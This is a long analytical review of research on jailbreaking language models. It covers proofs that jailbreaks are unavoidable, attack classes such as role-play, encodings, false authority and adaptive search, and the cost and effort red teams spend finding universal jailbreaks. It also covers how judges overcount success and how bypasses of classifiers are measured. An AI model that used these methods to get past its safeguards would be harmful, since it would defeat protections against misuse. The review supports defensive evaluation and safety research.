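The experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem. Lian and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models on 300 requests from HarmBench. Their attack presents a harmful request in a format that safety training did not cover, while keeping the text natural enough for the model to continue it. It succeeded on every request for 19 of the models, and its average success rate across all 23 was 98.03%.

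| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 98.67% |
| R2D2, trained specifically to resist attacks | 95.67% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 81.33% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 79.00% |
| Each of the other 19 models | 100% |

Nine of the 19 models complied with more than half of the requests when asked directly, without any attack. One of them, Zephyr, had little or no safety training.

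Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, is a more informative case. It complied with only 1.67% of direct requests. The best of the 14 other attacks raised compliance to 19.67%, and the new attack raised it to 100%. These results are good evidence that the model's refusals depended heavily on the format of the input.

The same results also show that safety training can carry over to inputs it probably never included. Seven of the other attacks add machine-optimised text, often nonsense, to a request, and six of these succeeded against Llama 3.1 less than 7% of the time. They kept the usual conversation format, so they would count as covered under Lian and colleagues' theory. Llama 3.1's refusals apparently carried over to strange wording but not to a strange format. A developer could include more formats in safety training, and Lian and colleagues recommend training on such boundary cases.

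They describe the vulnerability as universal and independent of model size. Within the Llama 2 family, however, the two larger models resisted noticeably better than the smallest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't fit the claim well.

The attack tries one variant after another until a judge model rates an answer as harmful or the attack reaches its limit on attempts. A success rate of 100% therefore means that at least one answer to each request passed, not that the model complied every time. This kind of search also tends to select answers that the judge wrongly rates as harmful.

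A classifier built on Llama 2 made the final assessment, following HarmBench's rules. Under those rules, an answer can count as a success even if it contains warnings, and harmful code can count even if it has errors. Some of the counted answers may therefore have been wrong or useless, so the success rate doesn't measure how much working knowledge the models revealed.

Most of the models date from 2023, and the largest has 72 billion weights, about a seventh as many as Beam. The "DeepSeek R1" in the test is an 8-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1. The attack also requires control over how the model's input is formatted, and it uses the model's next-token probabilities. Users of hosted models usually lack that control and often cannot see those probabilities. People who have downloaded a model have both, but they could also remove its refusals by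 harmful fine-tuning, so the attack adds little for them.

### Two earlier theorems

The best-known earlier proof is by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the bad source has a small share of the mixture, α. If a prompt contains sentences that the bad source is much more likely to produce than the good one, the bad source's share grows, and the model's next sentence is more likely to come from it.

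How quickly this happens depends on how different the two sources are. Wolf and colleagues measure the difference by the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the sources give to a sentence from the bad source. Call this difference d. Each such sentence then multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by about exp(d). They prove that a successful prompt exists with a length, in sentences, of:

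*(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) ÷ d*

Here ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the bad source, on a scale from −1 to 1. For Llama models, they estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20. Suppose log(1/α) is 18 and d is 5. The bad source then starts with a share of about one in 66 million, but each sentence multiplies its odds by about 148, so after four sentences the odds are about 7 to 1 in its favour. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a length of about 4.3 sentences.

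Making bad behaviour rarer helps little, because the required prompt length depends on the logarithm of α. If training made the bad source 1,000 times rarer, the prompt in this example would need only about 1.4 more sentences. A developer could in theory limit prompt length, but a limit of five or six sentences would make a model useless for most work.

The same mathematics covers some other defences. Safety instructions placed before the user's text increase the length of the prompt needed to bypass a refusal, in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of its input and make later refusals more likely, so the user has to write more. A developer can also generate several answers and show the user only the best-behaved one. Choosing among 1,000 answers adds log 1,000 ÷ d to the required prompt length, which is again about 1.4 sentences in the example.

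*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) considers a different limit, the highest average reward a model can achieve for a given divergence from the original model. In tests on safety and summarisation data, choosing the best of several answers came close to that limit. So if Wolf and colleagues' assumptions hold, a method can achieve nearly optimal average reward and still fail against a well-chosen prompt.

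In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues apply their result to any behaviour with a nonzero probability, but their proof also requires that the bad source keep behaving badly whatever text comes before, and that its starting share not depend on the text's length. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of the time at every sentence, regardless of what it has already read or written. Harmful text always has some probability, but each additional sentence makes an unbroken run of harmful sentences a thousand times less likely. A fixed share of a persistently bad source cannot produce that decline, so the theorem would not apply.

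Qi and colleagues found that real models, at least older ones, tended to continue a harmful answer once it had begun, roughly as the mixture would. Wolf and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. From the early part of the curve, they estimated that about three sentences would change the model's behaviour, which was close to the actual number. Training a model to switch to refusing partway through a harmful answer makes it less like the mixture they assume.

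They also found that d was about five times larger in the safety-trained Llama 2 than in the pretrained version. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger. This loosely fits Orgad and colleagues' later finding that safety training makes the weights behind harmful answers easier to separate from the rest. But the Llama 2 tests covered disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which take no expertise, so the results are not evidence that a short prompt would bring out accurate technical knowledge.

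The other earlier proof is in *Mission Impossible* (2024), where Su, Kempe and Ullrich divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to make a particular weapon, and a query, the way of asking about it. The attacker keeps the concept and changes the query. Su and colleagues count a model as jailbroken when the combined probability of all harmful answers reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the attacker would need about 100 tries to get one harmful answer.

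They assume that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible, and that the attacker can shift the model's probabilities towards them by a set amount. Under these assumptions, they prove that the chance of a successful jailbreak is at least:

*1 − c × (1 − Φ)*

This probability is for a model drawn at random from those that training might have produced. Φ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the attacker's strength and with the ratio of possible harmful answers to safe ones. Su and colleagues expect Φ to be close to 1, because people can word harmful answers in many ways and developers can write only a limited number of safe ones.

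The other quantity, c, measures how strongly training concentrates models in the region that the attacker cannot shift into harmful territory, compared with spreading them evenly over all possible sets of probabilities. If Φ is 0.999 and c is 10, the chance of a jailbreak is at least 99%. If c is 1,000, the guaranteed minimum is zero. Safety training aims to concentrate models in that safe region, so c could be very large. The theorem, titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", therefore gives a strong guarantee only if training has not already concentrated models there.

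The assumption that harmful answers remain possible is more plausible, because the formula for the ideal result of training never reduces an answer's probability to zero. Su and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for diverging from the original model, and they propose changing it. For a harmful request, their version measures divergence from the original model's response to a safer form of that request. This lowered the average attack success rate from 42.00% to 36.95% on HarmBench and from 28.40% to 20.89% on 100 requests from AdvBench. The model's helpfulness score fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. The improvement is modest, but it shows that developers can make jailbreaks less frequent even if there is a proof that they exist.

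### The cost of finding a bypass

Wolf and colleagues' formula gives the length of a successful prompt, not the effort needed to find it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 common words, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible 50-word prompts, so an attacker needs some way to search among them.

Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used the text it produced as prompts for the original. They also prove, with an extra assumption about how much the two sources vary, that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the bad source will succeed. They acknowledge that nobody can extract the bad source from a real model in practice, so they used the fine-tuned copy as a stand-in. Anyone who can make such a copy already has a model that misbehaves and has little reason to jailbreak the original. To attack a hosted model, they would usually have to build the stand-in from a different model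 and hope that its prompts also worked on the hosted one.

Su and colleagues' theorem takes the attacker's strength as an input. They suggest that this strength could correspond to the attacker's computing budget, but the theorem does not convert a budget into a shift in probabilities, so it cannot show how long a jailbreak would take. Lian and colleagues' minimum risk also doesn't account for how much searching an attacker would have to do, and their experiment demonstrates an easy search only on models whose inputs the attacker fully controls.

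The theorems could still be right about models that nobody has yet jailbroken, because a failed search doesn't prove that no jailbreak exists. But how hard a jailbreak is to find matters a great deal to a developer. A refusal that takes a skilled team several months to bypass protects against most of the people who might want to bypass it, even if it wouldn't stop a government.

### From one model to a whole system

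All three theorems describe the probabilities of a single model's answers. A hosted service can also run safeguard classifiers, and an answer they block has exactly zero probability of reaching the user. If they blocked every harmful answer, Wolf and colleagues' α would in effect be zero for the whole system, and Su and colleagues' assumption that harmful answers remain possible would be false.

Real classifiers make mistakes, so a bypass of the whole system may well exist. But a proof would have to cover the model and classifiers together, with assumptions that suit the combination. For example, if a prompt gets past a model's refusals in 10% of tries and the classifier misses 1% of the harmful answers, one try in 1,000 succeeds, assuming the two failures are independent. They probably aren't, because an attacker would look for prompts that defeat both, so the true rate could be much higher.

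The developer of a hosted model can also see the failed attempts. An attack that needs 1,000 tries is practical on a downloaded model, where nobody is watching, but on a hosted one the developer may close the attacker's account long before it succeeds. With an open-weight model, neither obstacle exists, so the attacker only has to bypass the model's refusals.

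## How a jailbreak test is designed and run

Testers measure how hard a jailbreak is to find by trying to find one. The result depends on choices they make before they start. A model can look secure in one test and vulnerable in another because the testers imitated different attackers, sought different outputs or stopped after different amounts of effort.

### Attackers, access and goals

Testers first decide which kind of user to imitate. A person with a chat account can type messages and read the replies. A customer with access to the model's API, which lets other software send it requests, can automate thousands of attempts. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can change the model itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that intermediate access, such as a service for fine-tuning a hosted model, can add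 weaknesses that are hard to fix.

Developers sometimes give testers more access than an outsider would get. OpenAI, for example, switched off the classifiers in its tests of Astra. The extra access helps testers find weaknesses, but the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with them.

The testers then choose goals, which are plain statements of the harmful things an attacker wants from the model, without any jailbreak added. Safeguards can be strong for one goal and absent for a similar one. AISI found that, even within a single category of misuse, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

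If every team writes its own goals and applies its own standard of success, nobody can compare their results. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues addressed this by releasing HarmBench, a shared framework for comparing attacks and defences (Raheja, Pochhi and Curie, 2024, *Recent advancements in LLM Red-Teaming*). Researchers still use it, but it often doesn't distinguish between models, because many score either close to zero, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, or 100%, as in Lian and colleagues'. Some testers of leading models now write harder goals with help from specialists and measure how much effort a jailbreak takes.

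### Classes of attack

In their influential paper *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that some jailbreaks work by exploiting competing objectives. Training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One way is to supply the opening of a harmful answer, as Qi and colleagues did.

Other jailbreaks work because safety training generalises less widely than a model's abilities do, so the model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Lian and colleagues' attack exploited this gap.

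Most common attacks fit one of these explanations reasonably well, and attackers often combine several. Some attacks also exploit weaknesses in the safeguards around the model.

| Class of attack | Weakness it probes |
|---|---|
| Role-play and fiction | Following instructions competes with refusing |
| Unfinished documents or code | Continuing text competes with refusing |
| False claims of authority | The model may not reliably put its developer's rules above a user's claims |
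| Encoding, translation or text inside images | The model understands forms that safety training barely covered or that a classifier cannot read |
| Escalation over several messages | A safeguard that checks one message at a time can miss an intention spread across many |
| Adaptive search | The attacker uses the system's replies to look for any gap that remains |

A more capable model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. AISI points out that it may even be easier to jailbreak if it can converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. In a public attack competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the models' robustness.

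Developers seem to have made progress against attacks that use simple disguises for harmful requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, using four families of automated attack. Attacks that obscured the request in a fixed way almost always failed. Most successes came from adaptive attacks, which repeatedly revise the prompt.

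### People and programs

In 2022, people did most of this work by hand. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 American crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. The assistant ran on models with 2.7, 13 or 52 billion weights, and each size came in four types:

- a plain language model
- a model with a prompt that showed it how to be helpful, honest and harmless
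- a model that drafted 16 replies, of which workers saw only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to get good ratings from that scoring model

The workers did not know which model they were testing. After each message, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

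Larger models were harder to attack only if they had gone through reinforcement learning. The models that chose among 16 drafts were the hardest to attack at every size, although they tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers. The models with the prompt were not significantly harder to attack than the plain ones, even though the same company's earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that it made them safer. This is a good reason to use live attackers, who can follow up on whatever the model says.

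Crowdsourcing has limits, though. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know what expertise any of them had. A crowdworker can recognise an insult but probably not a working laboratory protocol. Specialist red teams have largely taken over testing on dangerous technical subjects. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, explains that his team looks for jailbreaks that would help a user through a long harmful process, not for a single toxic remark.

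Automated testing started at about the same time. Perez and colleagues (2022) were among the first to have one language model write test prompts for another. According to Ganguli and colleagues, this method uncovered offensive remarks about groups of people and leaks of private training data. Later researchers trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for prompts that drew out harmful replies. Raheja and colleagues recount that these attacking models tended to reuse a few tricks, so other researchers changed the training to encourage variety.

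The newest testing programs search for universal jailbreaks, often on a very large scale. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for them in GPT-5.6. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Human testers often work with automated programs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's red team asked an AI system for help making a lethal mixture. When the system refused, the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied.

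### Attempts, judges and results

The number of attempts can change a result as much as the choice of attack. If an attack works on 5% of attempts, ten independent attempts will succeed at least once about 40% of the time, and 100 will more than 99% of the time. Two attack success rates are therefore hard to compare unless both teams allowed the same number of attempts.

Someone also has to decide which attempts succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues let the attackers decide. An automated test produces too many answers for people to read, so another model usually judges them, and it will make some mistakes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used a panel of three models to recheck every apparent success by majority vote.

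Reporting only whether testers broke a system is simplest, but it doesn't distinguish between systems. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so a system that held out for ten minutes would get the same result as one that held out for a day. An attack success rate does distinguish between systems, but it covers only the attacks the testers chose. The rate can be low even when another hour's work would have produced a jailbreak that succeeds almost every time.

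The time or money needed to find a jailbreak is more informative than whether one can be found, because it gives some idea of who could find one. It also shows whether a new safeguard has made jailbreaking harder, even if attackers still succeed eventually.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four flagship models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured the cost in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used each company's API, with its safeguards in place, to test four hosted models in June and July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

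The study started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. They included 23 ways to deliver a harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 ways to transform text or turn it into other media, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The study left out adaptive attacks because they would have cost too much to run on so many goals.

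The 360 goals included 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the goals plainly stated a harmful purpose. The other half asked for technical information with little legitimate use, without mentioning a purpose. Two specialists reviewed each goal in this second half. FAR.AI drafted the goals with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. It also used open-weight models to rate the drafts for the second half, because proprietary models frequently refused.

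Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly everything. FAR.AI put each goal to each model ten times and counted any compliant answer. Fable 5 complied with none of the 360, Sol and Gemini with one each, and Grok with 15.

FAR.AI classed a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the goals in one domain (54 of 72). An automated judge counted a success only if the answer complied, addressed the goal and contained at least half of the harmful content on a checklist. The judge did not test whether the content was accurate.

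Running all 1,500 combinations on every goal and every model would have taken more than two million attempts, so FAR.AI filtered them in stages. It first tried each combination on eight goals per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. It then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new goals and tested only those that worked on at least half of them on the full 72. The first stage should lose few good candidates, since a combination with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing it, assuming independent attempts. A combination with a rate of 25% has about an 11% chance.

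| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok, compared with about 6% of the random ones. But the expert doesn't seem to have found new kinds of weakness. On Grok and Gemini, the expert's combinations worked most often in largely the same domains as the random ones did.

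FAR.AI also tested three older models. It found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. In biology, the expert found ten in Grok 4.3 but none in the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the expert found about as many or more in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four flagships. One likely reason is that developers protect biology more heavily. Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of direct biology requests before the model produced an answer, but hardly any requests in other domains. Errors by the judge may also have contributed. FAR.AI's staff checked a sample of answers and found that the judge had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology goal would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold.

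The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol apply only to fixed attacks built from these techniques. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, adaptive attacks got some harmful answers from Fable 5. This shows that the model's safeguards can fail, but it doesn't contradict FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks, because the study counted successes on individual goals.

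### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak:

*cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates*

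This imaginary attacker tests each combination on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the rest on 95 more, for a total of 103. If one combination in ten passes the first test, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts per combination. The correction raises the estimated effort when the successful combinations are mostly variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find by chance.

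With this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology. Without the quick first test, the costs rise to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The costs depend heavily on the attacker's method, but Grok was the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini, under every setting FAR.AI tried.

The figures are less reliable for comparing domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives cyber as Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24. By the stop-at-the-first method, cyber was the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The announcement also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. The technical report contradicts this. It lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology,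 and most of those found by random search worked in only one domain.

FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either Fable 5 or Sol would cost an attacker at least about $14,200 on average. If three in every 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. FAR.AI found none, so the true share is probably lower, and an attacker should expect to try more than 330 combinations before finding one. A lucky attacker could succeed sooner. The minimum depends largely on how many combinations FAR.AI tested, so it can't show which model is harder to jailbreak.

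All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They cover the use of the model but not the attacker's time or the cost of opening new accounts if the developer closes the old ones.

### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long its experts must work to find a universal jailbreak. Its best-known comparison involves two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The earlier one took 10 minutes to break and the later one more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the one on the later system.

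The 10-minute attack involved finding and applying a weakness that was already public, whereas the later system required a new attack. Part of the rise is therefore the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one. Any measure of time or cost also applies only to the first person to find a jailbreak. If that person publishes it, others can use it within minutes until the developer fixes the problem.

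The improvement was also uneven. Davies reported in December 2025 that his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Jailbreak times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Open-weight models took little time to jailbreak.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". His team has kept developing more sophisticated attacks as defences have improved, so an hour of its work in 2025 probably achieved more than an hour in 2024. If so, the 40-fold rise understates how much stronger the safeguards became. But the figure comes from only two systems, and it measures how readily they complied, not whether their answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

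AISI does not appear to have published a newer comparison of this kind, but in May 2026 The Star reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The earlier figure of seven hours was for biology, so this does not show a decline. Davies had given 10 minutes for harms other than biology, and the increase suggests that at least one developer has since strengthened its protection against cyber misuse. FAR.AI's results also suggest this, since OpenAI's service blocked between 81% and 94% of direct cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol before the model produced an answer, while Google's blocked none of those sent to Gemini.

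## What a successful jailbreak proves and what a failed one does not

FAR.AI's dollar figures and AISI's hours measure how hard it is to make a model comply, but a successful jailbreak supports the third premise only if the model's answers are useful. A failed jailbreak is also easy to misread, because the weights may hold knowledge that the testers' prompts did not draw out.

### Four meanings of success

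Suppose a tester asks a model for a laboratory procedure that it should refuse to give, and then reports a success. That could mean any of these things:

- The model did not refuse. It may have opened eagerly and then written nothing of substance.
- The model answered the question. It gave steps for the procedure, though some may be wrong.
- The answer is correct. A skilled person who followed it would get the intended result.
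- The answer would help a capable person do harm. A correct answer might not, if the same steps are in a standard textbook.

Checking gets harder further down the list. A short program can find most refusals by searching for stock apologies. Testers need an answer key or an expert to check whether an answer is correct. To find out whether the answer would help anyone, they need to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

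### Empty jailbreaks

By early 2024, many papers were reporting jailbreaks that worked nearly every time. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) concluded that such claims were often exaggerated, largely because researchers counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. One paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into a language with few speakers, and printed the beginning of an alarming answer. When Souly and colleagues tried the same attack, GPT-4's full answers were mostly vague or incoherent.

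They put together 313 harmful requests in six categories. A person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour, which made the models' answers easier to check. A language model then scores each answer:

*score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2*

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that is neither specific nor convincing scores zero, the same as a refusal.

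To compare this judge with others, the researchers paid five people from a data-labelling company to rate 1,361 answers from four models under 17 jailbreaks. They included one model with no safety training left so that the sample would contain some truly harmful answers. The table shows how far each judge's scores were above or below the human ratings on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Automated judge | Average difference from human ratings |
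|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 |
| Language model asked whether the answer was a refusal | +0.354 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the answer was | +0.208 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 |

The judges that only checked for refusals overestimated jailbreak success the most. HarmBench's classifier did well, which somewhat supports the very high success rates Lian and colleagues measured with a classifier of this kind. But the StrongREJECT formula gives higher scores to answers that sound right, and the human raters may have missed errors that an expert would catch, so agreement with them is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

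Souly and colleagues also suspected that jailbreaks make models less able to answer. To separate ability from willingness, they tried 37 jailbreaks on the model without safety training, which would have complied anyway. The jailbreaks best at overcoming refusal in other models tended to get worse answers from this one and to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless exam questions.

An attacker can try more than one jailbreak, though. Most of the 37 jailbreaks scored poorly on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1, but taking the best answer to each request across all of them gave average scores of 0.95 to 0.99. An attacker would still have to recognise the best answer, which may require the expertise they hoped to get from the model.

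### The jailbreak tax

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. Harmful requests rarely have an answer key, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions that do. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse either mathematics or WMDP's biology questions, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers.

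In tests of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers reworded school math problems to mention harmful subjects, so that the model's safety training made it refuse them. The rewording could have made the problems harder, so the researchers also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

They defined the tax as:

*jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy*

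Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model did not refuse, so an attack that rarely works can still have a low tax. The 70-billion-weight Llama model originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. The most damaging attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, reduced that accuracy by 91%, so only about 8% of its answers were right.

Some attacks largely preserved the model's accuracy, including fine-tuning the refusals away and filling the prompt with examples of compliance. The training to refuse therefore can't have destroyed much of the model's ability, and the model still had that ability when other jailbreaks made it answer wrongly. This fits the second premise, although the refusals were artificial and the subjects harmless.

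How often an attack worked did not predict its jailbreak tax, the drop in accuracy it caused. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, attacks that overcame refusal more than 99% of the time reduced accuracy by up to 26%. When Nikolić and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, the drop was similarly large at all three sizes for most attacks.

### Criminal knowledge or criminal language

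A jailbroken model can also answer wrongly because it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) suspected that many jailbroken models merely imitate the language of crime, and that automated judges score the imitation as knowledge. They generated questions on drug production, explosives and firearms, and financial fraud from manuals and underground forums, then used them to test models without jailbreaks.

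Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered each four-choice question three times, with the options in a different order each time. They were right all three times on 48% to 58% of the questions, and right at least once on 82% to 84%. Yan and colleagues take the higher figures to mean that the models "retain considerable latent harmful knowledge".

Guessing could explain most of the difference between the two figures. Someone who guesses at random three times will be right at least once 58% of the time. A model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would be right all three times on about 51% of the questions and at least once on about 79%. The stricter figure is much better evidence, because three random guesses are all right only 1 time in 64. It suggests that the models knew roughly half of this material, which is a lot, but a user who couldn't tell which answers were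 right would be taking a serious risk.

The models did worse in other formats. They judged 62% to 67% of true-or-false statements correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Their answers to open questions contained only 17% to 28% of the expected keywords.

These scores may understate what models know today. The answer key comes partly from underground texts that could be wrong, so a model's correct answer could be marked wrong. Yan and colleagues also tested 14 other models on the four-choice questions. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 67% to 70% of them correctly all three times, depending on the subject.

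Their test of automated judges casts more doubt on published success rates. They wrote 50 harmful questions with accurate answers, then replaced all the facts in the answers with false claims while keeping the malicious tone. Four models judged the false answers, each using five published sets of instructions. Across the 20 combinations, the judges labelled an average of 76% of the false answers as jailbreaks. They labelled every false answer a jailbreak in four combinations and none in only one.

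### Jailbreaks that leave abilities intact

More recent evidence suggests that the most capable models lose little ability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study of its own models, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models under 28 jailbreaks, using harmless questions from five science benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers who had worked against real safeguards, and 19 of them disguised the text with a cipher.

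When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. The more capable models could read ciphers that the weaker ones couldn't, which explains part of the difference in accuracy loss.

The loss also depended on the task. Averaged over the models, it was 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions, which mostly test recall, and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions that require more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, jailbreaks lowered the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore lose little of its ability to recall facts and still do much worse on a long project.

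Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated technique, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on harmless questions by only about 2%. On a separate set of 25 requests about harmful biology, it got 92% to 100% of exchanges with three Claude models past Anthropic's classifiers. But Zhu and colleagues did not check whether the answers to the harmful requests were correct. They counted any exchange the classifier didn't block as evasion, so a refusal could count too.

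Zhu and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was much lower for more capable models, while Nikolić and colleagues had found that greater capability did not reduce it. The choice of attacks probably explains some of the disagreement. The attacks with the highest tax in the earlier study used another model to rewrite the prompt, which can garble a question so badly that even a very capable model gets it wrong. Most of the newer study's attacks used fixed ciphers, which a capable model can decode. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and reported the best result. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, which seems right, since an attacker can also look for jailbreaks with a low tax.

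### What a thousand failures rule out

A test that finds no jailbreak says less than it seems to. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts, each with the same probability *p* of success, and all of them fail. The probability of this result is:

*(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰*

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, the same limit as for FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations. The test therefore rules out higher rates with 95% confidence, but the true rate could be anything lower, including zero.

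If 1,000 jailbreak attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success, and a million attempts by users would produce about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate still possible is 3 divided by the number of failed attempts, so testers would need about three million failures and no successes to rule out a rate of one in a million.

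Real attempts are rarely independent, which weakens the conclusion further. Suppose the 1,000 attempts consist of 100 variations on each of ten ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together. The testers have then effectively made only ten attempts, and ten failures are compatible with as many as 26% of such ideas working.

The calculation also assumes that attackers choose their attempts the way the testers did. An adaptive attacker's chance of success can rise with every attempt. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a safeguard that stopped a fixed attack on HarmBench almost every time but failed in about a third of episodes once the attacker adapted to it.

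*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a larger change for one defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attacks in a fixed test succeeded 2% of the time, but an attack that searched for weaknesses in that particular defence succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers also easily got past a jailbreak defence based on a similar idea.

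A single successful jailbreak is no better than a failed one for estimating risk. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure doesn't show how likely failures are, and that results from one search method may not carry over to another.

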